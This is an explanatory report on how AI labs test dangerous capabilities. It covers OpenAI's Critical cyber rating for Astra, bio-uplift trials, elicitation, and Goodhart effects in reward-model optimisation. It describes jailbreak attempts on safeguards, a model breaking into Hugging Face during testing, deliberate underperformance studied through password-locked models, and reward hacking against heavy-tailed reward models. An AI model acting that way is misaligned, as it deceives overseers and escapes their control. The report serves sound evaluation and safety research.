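The wording "cannot rule out" means that a developer must act unless it can show that a model is below the threshold. OpenAI acted once it could no longer show this for Astra, before it had shown that the model was above the threshold. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, monitored every use of the model as an agent, and planned tests with government agencies and outside safety organisations. The final rating came 25 days later, and waiting for it would have left people working with a Critical model under weaker controls in the meantime.

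*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI considered its framework, most of which dated from 2023, a poor fit for the systems it was now building. Another of its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI still used the framework's existing threshold to rate Astra.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, announced the Critical rating and described the evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures how well a model can develop attacks from known flaws. A perfect score shows that the model is at least as good as the test can measure, but not how much better. The score may also be misleading, because Astra could have been trained on information about those flaws, a problem researchers call contamination.

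OpenAI therefore built a newer version from 20 serious flaws made public between June and August 2026. Astra did much better on it than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, while writing far less text. A test with 20 tasks gives only a rough score. If a model solved 10, for example, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. During the test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. It could not have memorised those, so contamination can't explain the whole result.

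Experts then led assessments in which Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and a well-protected operating system and turned them into working attacks. This evidence is much closer to the wording of the threshold than a benchmark score, but deciding whether it met the threshold still took judgement. The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and OpenAI described success against two, along with the benchmark results. Generalising from two difficult targets was reasonable, since weaker systems would probably be easier to attack. A company that wanted to avoid the rating could have insisted on testing more systems first.

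The rating required safeguards against malicious people using Astra and against Astra taking harmful actions nobody had authorised. OpenAI had already delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened these safeguards. It concluded that they sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, and planned to release Astra while initially limiting its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

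The model's refusals alone were not enough to support this conclusion. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore also relies on automatic screening of conversations and closer monitoring of suspicious accounts.

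OpenAI wrote the threshold, chose the tests, rated the model and judged the safeguards. Under its framework, an internal group of company leaders makes recommendations, senior management accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The Critical rating went against the company's commercial interest, which makes it more believable. Outside review would be most useful for the company's conclusion that the safeguards were good enough for release, which did not go against that interest.

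### Proposals for common thresholds

Companies that set their own thresholds have a reason to set them high, because a strict one could delay their models while competitors go ahead. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared standards to keep people in control. One of its two principles is that there should be limits, changing over time, on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. The other is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds.

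According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI wants to use pretraining loss as a common measure, alongside other tests, to judge when a model has reached a threshold. The first safety check would concern how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI has not proposed a figure for the first threshold or specified what evidence a model would need to pass the check.

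Cotra supports the general idea. In a comment quoted by Mowshowitz, she calls perplexity a natural measure to track and limit in many possible schemes for controlling the pace of AI development. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is fair for now, since the proposed limit has no number and so can't stop anyone. But the loss data OpenAI has published give other developers and governments a starting point for negotiating one.

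Loss is a better guide to when to test a model than to whether the model is safe. Developers can measure it easily during training, before a model has learned to act as an agent. If they agreed to stop for a full assessment whenever loss fell by 0.03, for example, OpenAI would have had to stop about every 16 months at the old rate of progress and would now have to stop about every ten weeks. Developers would also need a second trigger for improvements made after pretraining, because a rule based only on loss would have required few assessments between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

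## Checking AI capability tests when the harm has never occurred

A rule that makes developers stop for an assessment is useful only if the assessment's tests track danger. For an AI-assisted pandemic, there are no past cases to check them against.

Developers can only partly check these tests. They can test each step on the path to harm separately, plant a problem in a model to see whether a test detects it, compare scores with milder harms that do occur, and register predictions before the next model arrives. These checks can reveal that a test is misleading, but passing all of them wouldn't prove that it tracks the risk of catastrophe.

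### Testing one link at a time

Several steps separate a biology benchmark from an attack:

good answers → better plans → success in the laboratory → a working weapon → an attack

Researchers can test the early steps on a path to harm, but must not test the last ones. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that each step needs its own evidence, and that support for one step doesn't automatically extend to the rest.

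Uplift trials test whether a model's good answers help people do better. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that people use "uplift" in conflicting ways, and recommends naming the AI system, the outcome, the population and the comparison instead. The table lists these details for three studies of people without expertise. In each, the comparison group could search the internet but not use language models.

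| Study | Models | Participants | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trial | Leading models of June to August 2025 | 153 novices | Completing three core tasks | 5.2% with models, 6.6% without |
| Written and computer tasks | Mostly models of mid-2025 | 57 novices | Correct answers on eight sets of biology tasks | Over 17% with models, about 5% without |
| Attack plans | An unreleased model, in a study published in July 2026 | 527 non-experts | Experts' ratings of the plans | Confirmed uplift for radiological weapons only |

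Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the laboratory trial at Active Site, a nonprofit, and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 77 people to have access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers, and 76 to work without models. Participants had eight weeks to attempt tasks that modelled parts of the work of making a virus. Four people with models completed all three core tasks, as did five without.

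The trial had too few successes to show whether models raised or lowered the success rate. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate with models runs from a quarter of the rate without them to 2.6 times that rate. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19% and 40%. At the rate they observed without models, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

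The trial also showed signs of a smaller benefit. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with models than without them. After the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect from those models, but not against a doubling.

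### Why novices did better on paper

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect on tasks that people could do at a computer. They summarise it as novices being 4.16 times more accurate with models, a figure that *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) repeats. But this is an odds ratio, and the share of correct answers rose by a factor of about 3.5. The study randomly assigned only 47 of its 57 participants to work with or without models. The other ten alternated between the two.

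Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have lowered their scores.

Both studies used models from about the same time, so progress in AI can't explain the gap between their results. A benchmark score was a poor proxy for what novices could do in a laboratory. Whether it remains one depends on why the novices failed. Newer models might help if the advice was bad, but better text from a model might not help much if the novices lacked practical skill.

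Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that bad advice was a large part of the problem. They reviewed participants' conversations and notebooks from a task that began with choices people could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people with models as choosing correctly, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used a combination that could have worked. Twelve people succeeded at the whole task, so the success rate at the practical stage may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56).

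The people who chose correctly may also have been better at practical work, in which case the others would not have matched that 41% even if they had chosen correctly. But Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better, so the laboratory result is weak evidence about current models. Developers can update it without repeating the whole trial by asking each new model the questions whose answers misled people in 2025.

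### Good instructions without uplift

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, tested the link between a model's answers and written attack plans. The Amazon-led study covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some participants planned with a model from the start, some worked without one throughout, and some planned without one and then used it to revise their plans. Experts rated the plans without knowing who had used the model.

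An improvement counted as uplift only if it was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the rating scale, for both new and revised plans. Only radiological plans met this standard. For chemical weapons, however, experts rated the model's instructions as at least expert-level in 69% of cases. A test of instruction quality alone would have indicated a risk for all four types of weapon.

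People revised their plans with the model on a second day, but no group spent a second day revising without it, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra time. Requiring uplift on new plans as well reduces this problem. More fundamentally, nobody carried out the plans, so the experts' estimates of success remain opinions.

An older study used a similar measure. RAND, a research organisation, compared 15 teams planning biological attacks with and without models from the summer of 2023 and found no significant difference, as Gupta and colleagues recount. Citing that result as reassurance about models released three years later would be a mistake.

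### A check on tests of AI research ability

Developers often use programming tests to help judge whether a model could automate AI research. In 2025 METR tested whether good scores meant faster work. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools, which mostly ran Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the programmers had expected it to save them 24% of their time and afterwards believed it had saved 20%.

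METR began a follow-up later that year with newer tools. Programmers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both margins of error included zero. METR considered these figures unreliable because many programmers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the trial may have understated its benefit.

The first trial is a good reason to distrust both programming benchmarks and people's impressions of their own speed. But it provides little evidence about 2026 models, and fixing familiar software is only one part of AI research. The follow-up also shows that once people depend on a tool, it is hard to recruit a comparison group willing to work without it.

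### Ruling danger out and ruling it in

A low score on a capability test rules out danger only if a dangerous model would almost certainly have scored high, and a high score shows that a model is dangerous only if a safe one would almost certainly have scored low. Many tests meet only one of these conditions. For example, a model that can't answer textbook questions about viruses probably can't guide someone through making one, but a model that answers them all may still be useless in a laboratory.

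In an article on lessons from the laboratory trial, METR (2026) explains that companies could until recently use biology benchmarks to help rule out risk, because models did worse than experts. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was outperforming 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The benchmarks could no longer rule out danger, and they had never been designed to show that a model was dangerous.

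Harder tests can restore some of the lost information. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which OpenAI asks a model to predict whether experiments will support particular hypotheses. The test uses 21 results that seven academics had not yet shared publicly, so the model can't have memorised the answers. It still measures only the model's knowledge, and not what a person could do with that knowledge.

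Even a well-chosen test can't rule out danger if testers don't get the model to do its best. Researchers call this process elicitation, and it includes writing good prompts, providing tools, allowing enough attempts and sometimes giving the model extra training. Suppose 20 of 100 models are dangerous. With strong elicitation, 90% of the dangerous models and 30% of the safe ones score high on a test. With weak elicitation, those figures fall to 45% and 15%.

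| Elicitation | Score | Dangerous models | Safe models | Share that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | High | 18 | 24 | 43% |
| Strong | Low | 2 | 56 | 3% |
| Weak | High | 9 | 12 | 43% |
| Weak | Low | 11 | 68 | 14% |

In this example, a high score is equally informative whether elicitation is weak or strong. But a model with a low score is four times as likely to be dangerous if elicitation was weak. A developer who wants to release a model therefore has to show both that the model failed the test and that the testers tried hard to elicit the capability.

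### How testers miss an ability

Elicitation can be weak because testers give the model too little computing power. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) discusses a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Testers limit how many tokens, or pieces of text, a model may process. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A low score at 10 million tokens therefore doesn't show that an attacker with a larger token budget would also do poorly.

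Too few attempts can have the same effect. With 100 million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, never completed the whole attack in 10 attempts. In April, GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Anterola and colleagues list Opus 4.6's success rate as below 5%, but ten failures are consistent with a rate as high as 26%.

One proposal is to strengthen safeguards once a model's success rate is distinguishable from zero, meaning that the lower end of its confidence interval is above zero. This condition is meant to prevent a single lucky success from triggering the rule. But with the type of interval proposed, one success always puts the lower end above zero, so any success triggers the rule. That is still sensible if everyone agrees on the number of attempts. Otherwise, a developer could lower its chance of triggering the rule by making fewer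 attempts. For example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row.

In uplift trials, participants have to draw out the model's abilities themselves, and they may not be good at it. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outperformed novices who were using models. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded a picture, although a picture might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. But people who used the models more did no better on the one task where researchers checked this, so more practice might not have helped. A trial of inexperienced users is a fair test of what such people can do now, but it can't rule out that they could do more after a year of practice or with better software built around the same model.

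A test can measure a model's ceiling, which is the best it can do in several attempts, or its floor, which is what it can do every time. If a model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly on each independent attempt, it has a 99% chance of being right at least once in five attempts, but only an 8% chance of being right in all five.

Whether the ceiling or the floor matters more depends on the user. An expert who can recognise a wrong answer can keep asking until the model gets it right, so they benefit from the ceiling. A novice may act on the first answer, as many did in the laboratory trial. Testing the ceiling is the safer way to rule out danger from skilled attackers, but it may exaggerate how much the model helps everyone else.

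### Planting a known problem

Testers can check how well their methods elicit hidden skills by trying them on models deliberately trained to have one. For example, a developer could train ten copies of a model to exploit flaws in an invented programming language, leave ten other copies unchanged, and give all 20 to a testing team without revealing which are which. If the team finds the skill in only six of the ten trained copies, a low score on that test can't rule out similar skills in other models.

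In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only when a prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden ability without it. Further training on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough. This is encouraging, but good demonstrations of a dangerous task may be hard to obtain, and a model that deliberately underperforms may not behave like a password-locked one.

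Missing a planted problem is more informative than finding one, because a miss proves that the test can overlook that kind of problem, while a success covers only the kind that someone thought to plant.

A developer can also fix a problem and repeat the test to see whether the result changes. When Amazon's team found uplift for radiological weapons, it retrained the model and strengthened its filters, and uplift in a repeat test was no longer above the threshold. The test evidently responds to changes in the model. But the retraining targeted the weaknesses found in the first test, so the result doesn't show that the model would be equally safe against other approaches.

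### Comparing scores with milder harms

There may be no catastrophic cyberattacks on record, but data thefts and ransomware attacks are common. If a hacking test is a good proxy, models with higher scores should also give criminals more help with these attacks. Researchers could check this by comparing the number of attacks involving each model per million users, among models with similar safeguards. Total counts would be a poor measure because the most popular model would probably appear in the most attacks even if it were no better at hacking.

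As in mining, milder events are mainly useful for predicting worse events of the same type. A test that predicts which models help with scam emails has not been shown to predict which models would help with attacks on power grids.

There are far fewer cases in biology. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which scientists used Claude for research that raised concerns about weapons. Five cases are too few to calibrate a test. If such cases occur at random, the long-run average could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 12 over the same period, counting only the ones Anthropic detects. But the five cases suggest that the trials may be studying the wrong people, since the trials recruited novices and these users were scientists. METR would like trials of expert teams, but warns that they will be much harder to run, because experts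 are harder to recruit and success in original research is harder to define.

### Registering predictions

People can explain almost any result after seeing it. If they write down what they expect beforehand, the result tests their understanding of how scores relate to harm.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues did this for the laboratory trial. They asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median forecasts were that 12% of people would succeed without models and 27% with them. The actual figures were 6.6% without models and 5.2% with them. The virologists were the least accurate, predicting 30% and 40%, and the superforecasters were the most accurate. The groups were small, so the size of the gaps between them is uncertain, but Parry and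 colleagues found the ranking robust.

The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the results. When asked to imagine that a later trial had found a success rate of 25% with models and 5% without, they put the risk at 0.7%. These estimates are the closest equivalent in biology to the slope that medical researchers fit between a surrogate and deaths, but they are entirely opinion.

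Some of the forecasters' predictions have not been tested yet. They expect 7% of participants with access to AI models to succeed if someone repeats the trial with 2026 models, and 11% with 2030 models. A result of 30% would show that the forecasters had inferred too much from one trial of older models.

Such trials are slow. The first took four people more than a year to set up and run and cost $1.9 million, and four new leading models were launched while it was under way. METR suggests running one about every six months to validate the quicker benchmarks that developers use in between. This approach works only if developers can tighten safeguards after a bad result, which they can't do for a model whose files anyone has been able to download.

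### Estimating expected harm

An uplift trial estimates one part of the risk, the chance that an attempt succeeds. An expected-harm model combines it with two others:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose criminals attempt a certain kind of break-in 10,000 times a year, succeed 1% of the time and do $500,000 of damage with each success. The expected harm is $50 million a year. A new model then doubles the success rate to 2% and attracts more criminals, raising the number of attempts to 15,000 a year. The expected harm rises to $150 million. An analyst who considered only the success rate would have predicted $100 million and missed half of the increase.

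The developer can also limit who uses the model. If checks on customers prevent 95% of the additional harm, it falls from $100 million to $5 million. The reliability of the checks therefore matters as much as the model's test score.

For an attack with several stages, the chance of success is itself a product. Suppose a group has a 50% chance of making a sound plan, then a 20% chance of obtaining what it needs, a 5% chance of producing a weapon and a 20% chance of using it successfully:

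0.50 × 0.20 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.001

A model that made every plan perfect would only double the overall risk, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500, while one that raised the chance of production from 5% to 50% would multiply it by ten. Scores on benchmarks that mostly test planning may therefore rise sharply while the overall risk changes little. Multiplying the chances for each stage can also underestimate the risk, because a group may have several ways to complete a stage. If it has two independent ways of obtaining what it needs, each with a 20% chance of working, the chance of completing that stage is 36%.

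### Why cyber risk got a figure and biology did not

Anterola and colleagues applied this model to both kinds of risk, hoping to replace developers' differently worded thresholds with a common standard. For cyberattacks, they started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year (range $100 billion to $1 trillion). They divided this among kinds of attack and estimated how an AI model as capable as Mythos Preview would change the cost of each. They estimated that the AI model would add $67.9 billion a year in total if anyone could use it.

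They acknowledge that this figure is an illustration. They chose most of the inputs themselves and assumed that AI doesn't help defenders. About 73% of the harm comes from high-volume crimes such as scam emails and common malware, which the simulated network attack doesn't measure. If better defences prevented three-quarters of that harm, the total would fall to about $31 billion.

Their main conclusion is more reliable than the figure. They compare the extra harm with a benchmark of $1 billion, taken from a Californian law on catastrophic AI risks. Even with the lowest estimate of cybercrime, the extra harm would be about $14 billion. It would fall below the benchmark only if their assumptions about the model's effects were also far too high.

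For biology, they declined to give a figure because they had no data for any of the three inputs. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that the number of attempts is effectively zero, nobody has observed the full sequence succeed, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Suppose there is one serious attempt every ten years and a success would kill a million people. The expected toll is then one death a year if the chance of success is 1 in 100,000 and 10,000 deaths a year if it is 1 in 10, and we can't tell from any existing trial which is closer.

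Cyber estimates can improve because crime reports and simulated attacks will eventually reveal which ones are wrong, but biological estimates have no such check. Anterola and colleagues found no biology test that covers the whole path to harm, still has room for higher scores and has been confirmed by outside groups. Anthropic's trials with experts come closest. Participants scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just short of the twofold increase that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. Opus 4.6 then seemed slightly less helpful. The samples were small and the results came without margins of error, so the rise and the fall could both be chance.

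To set a biological threshold, Anterola and colleagues would need separate estimates of how much models help with obtaining materials, producing a weapon and delivering it. They suggest asking panels of experts for these estimates, with explicit ranges of uncertainty, and triggering safeguards if the combined chance of success could plausibly have doubled. Because the virologists' predictions for the laboratory trial were so inaccurate, such panels should first have to predict some results that researchers can check.

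## Why optimisation breaks an indicator, and when it does not

An indicator can pass every check described so far and still fail once somebody's bonus or product launch depends on it. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which this happens:

- Regressional: choosing the best score also chooses lucky errors. If the fuel-depot company copies the depot that had the fewest leaks last year, it is partly copying good luck.
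- Extremal: pressure pushes the indicator into a range where its old link to the goal no longer holds. Lowering high blood sugar helps many patients, but lowering it much further can kill them.
- Causal: someone acts on the indicator in a way that bypasses its link to the goal. Suppose careful training makes AI models safer and also raises their scores on a safety quiz. A developer who trains a model on the quiz answers will raise the score without making the model safer.
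- Adversarial: other people have their own goals and respond to the measure. The depot managers who hid leaks to earn a bonus are one example. In the traditional story, which may not be true, British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

These kinds of failure often occur together but need different remedies. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the regressional kind as the easiest to deal with, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it. The extremal kind is harder to anticipate because doing so requires extrapolating beyond the data.

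### Picking the best of 1,000

Suppose a developer has 1,000 versions of a model and a safety test. The versions' true safety and the test's random error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 10 points.

The variance of the scores is 10² + 10² = 200, so their standard deviation is 14.1 points. The highest of 1,000 normal values is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning version scores about 46 points above average. True safety accounts for half the variance in the scores, and therefore for half of the winner's expected lead:

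real gain = apparent gain × Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(error)) = 46 × 100/200 = 23

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves a general form of this result. The winner is still a good choice. A version picked at random would be average, and the safest of the 1,000 would be about 32 points above average, so choosing by the test achieves about 70% of the possible improvement. But the winner's score overstates its safety. If the developer's policy requires a version that is truly 40 points above average, the winner appears to qualify, but the chance that it does is less than 1%.

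Under these assumptions, testing more versions keeps helping. The best of a million versions would score about 69 points above average and actually be about 34 points safer. The developer can correct for the exaggeration by halving the apparent gain or by testing the winner again. A retest works only if its errors are independent of the first test's. If the same badly written question inflates the same version's score each time, the retest will repeat the mistake.

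The correlation between score and true safety is 0.71 across all versions, but about 0.25 among the top 0.1%. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, call this pattern benign. As selection gets stricter, the correlation among the remaining options falls towards zero, but their true value keeps rising. They prove that this can happen even if the errors are correlated with true value, provided that both are normally distributed and true value varies more than the error does. A weak correlation among the top candidates therefore doesn't show that selection has stopped improving safety.

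### When the errors have heavy tails

Now suppose that one version in 1,000 triggers a bug in the scoring software, which adds a random amount between 100 and 10,000 points. The bug is unrelated to safety. If any candidate triggers it, that candidate wins, and on average it is no safer than a version picked at random.

| Versions tried | Chance that at least one triggers the bug | Average real gain |
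|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 11 points |
| 100 | 10% | 16 points |
| 1,000 | 63% | 8 points |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 0 points |

Trying 100 versions is better than trying 10, but trying 10,000 is no better than choosing at random. A validation study of 50 versions would probably miss the problem, because there is a 95% chance that none of them triggers the bug.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if an indicator's error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the real gain from selection shrinks to nothing as selection gets stricter. This happens because an extreme score is then far more likely to come from an extreme error than from an extremely good option. If the error is still independent but has a light enough tail, and true value has no upper limit, the real gain grows without limit.

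They were mainly interested in how developers train language models. Developers usually collect people's choices between pairs of answers and use them to train a reward model, which predicts how much people would like an answer. Reinforcement learning then makes highly rated answers more likely. To limit the damage from errors in the ratings, developers often penalise the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's behaviour has moved from its starting point.

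Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty can fail when the ratings have heavy tails. A model could give ordinary answers almost all the time and, once in 100,000 answers, give one rated at a million. Its average rating would rise by 10, but its behaviour would hardly change and its answers would be no more useful. Developers can instead use best-of-n, which means generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest rating. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that this avoids the severe form of the problem for a broad class of heavy-tailed ratings.

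The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light tails. The scores that one of them, Starling 7B, gave to 16,000 answers from a chat model looked roughly normally distributed. Light tails are only partly reassuring, because the theorem for them also requires the errors to be independent of true value. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested a Starling reward model of the same size on programming problems. Choosing the highest-scoring of 32 answers gave correct programs 16.5 percentage points less often than choosing at random.

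Optimisation can break an indicator with normally distributed errors if those errors are larger for bad options than for good ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyses the case in which every answer is either right or wrong. Suppose right answers score 1.5 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1.5. A right answer then beats a wrong one 80% of the time. But the scores of wrong answers are more spread out, so with enough answers the highest score will probably belong to a wrong one. If half the answers are right, the highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring right one at about 900 answers.

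Yano and colleagues give a formula for this crossover:

n ≈ exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

Here it gives only 90. It correctly identifies what matters, but it is too rough to set a limit on n.

Majka and El-Mhamdi describe a worse case, where errors have a heavy tail and the least valuable options tend to have the largest errors. In one version, the average option is worth 1, but options that score above 100 are worth only about 0.0001 on average. They call this strong Goodhart, because selecting for high scores drives the true value towards its minimum.

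### Rewarding the task that can be measured

An indicator can also cause harm even when it has no error. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, argue that employers often pay fixed wages, even when they have good, objective measures of output, because most jobs include several tasks that compete for the worker's time and attention. If the employer pays for the task it can measure, the worker puts less effort into the others.

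Suppose a depot manager has 40 hours a week to divide between replacing seals and checking the earthing. Head office counts leaks accurately but doesn't measure the state of the earthing. Leaks and faulty earthing can each cause fires, and the expected number of fires from each cause per 1,000 years is 40 divided by the weekly hours the manager spends preventing it.

| | Hours on seals | Hours on earthing | Fires from leaks | Fires from lightning | All fires |
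|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 20 | 20 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Bonus for few leaks | 32 | 8 | 1.25 | 5 | 6.25 |

With the bonus, fires from leaks fall by 38% but total fires rise by 56%, even though the manager reports every leak honestly and works as many hours as before. A fixed wage works better here because it gives the manager no reason to neglect the earthing, but only if the manager is willing to do both tasks without a bonus.

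The problem arises only if the tasks compete for the manager's attention. If she walks past the earthing cables whenever she inspects the seals, a bonus for few leaks may improve the upkeep of both. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest dividing jobs so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. The company could then pay the seal fitter a bonus and the electrician a fixed wage.

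### Over-optimised reward models

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how the real gain in quality changes as optimisation against a reward model increases. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model as the "gold" standard. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to imitate its choices. Then they optimised language models against the smaller reward models and scored the results with the gold one.

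The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n, the gold score followed the curve

R = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = α/2β. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the results are:

| Answers to choose from | d | Real gain |
|---|---|---|
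| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 10 million | 3.89 | 0.86 |

In this example, choosing from 10 million answers is slightly worse than choosing from 10. Gao and colleagues worked out the shape of the curve from data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning they found a similar curve, R = d(α − β ln d). Larger reward models and more training data reduced the decline. A KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting point, and had much the same effect as stopping training early.

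Independent normal errors can't explain the decline, because they only make the real gain smaller than the apparent one. Gao and colleagues think most of it was extremal. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and optimisation will then produce answers that are far too long. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depended on true quality, but acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones they tested.

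The experiment's gold standard was itself a model, so the results do not measure any gap between its ratings and what people want. The language models, from the GPT-3 family, were also too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately. Gao and colleagues warned that the curve might not hold for models that could.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same problem in language models trained directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. The curve for reinforcement learning also fitted these results.

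Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a much larger gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons between answers. They also derived an upper limit on the real gain:

real gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

In this formula, σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given question. If p is 1 and K is large, the gain is at most 3.9σ with a thousand comparisons and 5.4σ with a million. Once K exceeds the logarithm in the formula, more optimisation can't raise this limit, but it can still exploit errors. For best-of-n, K is roughly ln n − 1, so the number of answers worth choosing from grows at most roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

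That gives developers a reason to collect more validation data before they optimise harder. The exact shape of the relationship is less certain, because two curves fit the results for the smallest reward models almost equally well. One based on the square root of the logarithm of M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain, and one based on the logarithm itself explained 99.0%.

Over-optimisation was uncommon in the 65 combinations of a reward model and a task that Gui and colleagues studied, with 32 answers to each question. In six combinations, all on the same programming benchmark, the top eighth of answers by score were worse than average. One reward model was most accurate when choosing between two answers, and was 5.9 percentage points less accurate when choosing from 32.

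These results also suggest that accuracy checks are better warning signs than the spread of the top scores. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) proposes choosing the top answer when the scores have a light tail and being more cautious when the tail is heavy. In Gui and colleagues' data, however, the spread of the top scores was no better than guessing at predicting where a limit on n would help. Checking whether the top-scoring answers were correct worked very well. So did an ordinary measure of how often a reward model ranks a right answer above a wrong one, so standard validation is still useful.

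### Searching outside the tested sample

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) contains a small example of how an indicator can pass validation and then fail. A model can give three answers to a question:

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

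Across the model's usual answers, the correlation between quality and score is 0.88. But an optimiser that picks the highest-scoring answer will always pick C, the worst one. A validation sample of 30 answers has a 55% chance of not including C.

Validation estimates how well an indicator works on average across the options in the sample, so common kinds of option count most. An optimiser selects the option with the best score, however rare that kind of option is. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how strong optimisation moves a model towards answers that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the reward model's ratings are least reliable.

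The size of the test sample limits how hard anyone can safely select with an indicator. Gui and colleagues show that choosing the best of n options depends mostly on the top 1/n of scores. If an indicator fails only for the 0.1% of options it scores highest, someone choosing from 30 will rarely notice, but someone choosing from several thousand will usually pick one of the failures. A test with 32 answers per question therefore doesn't show that the indicator is safe for choosing from 10,000.

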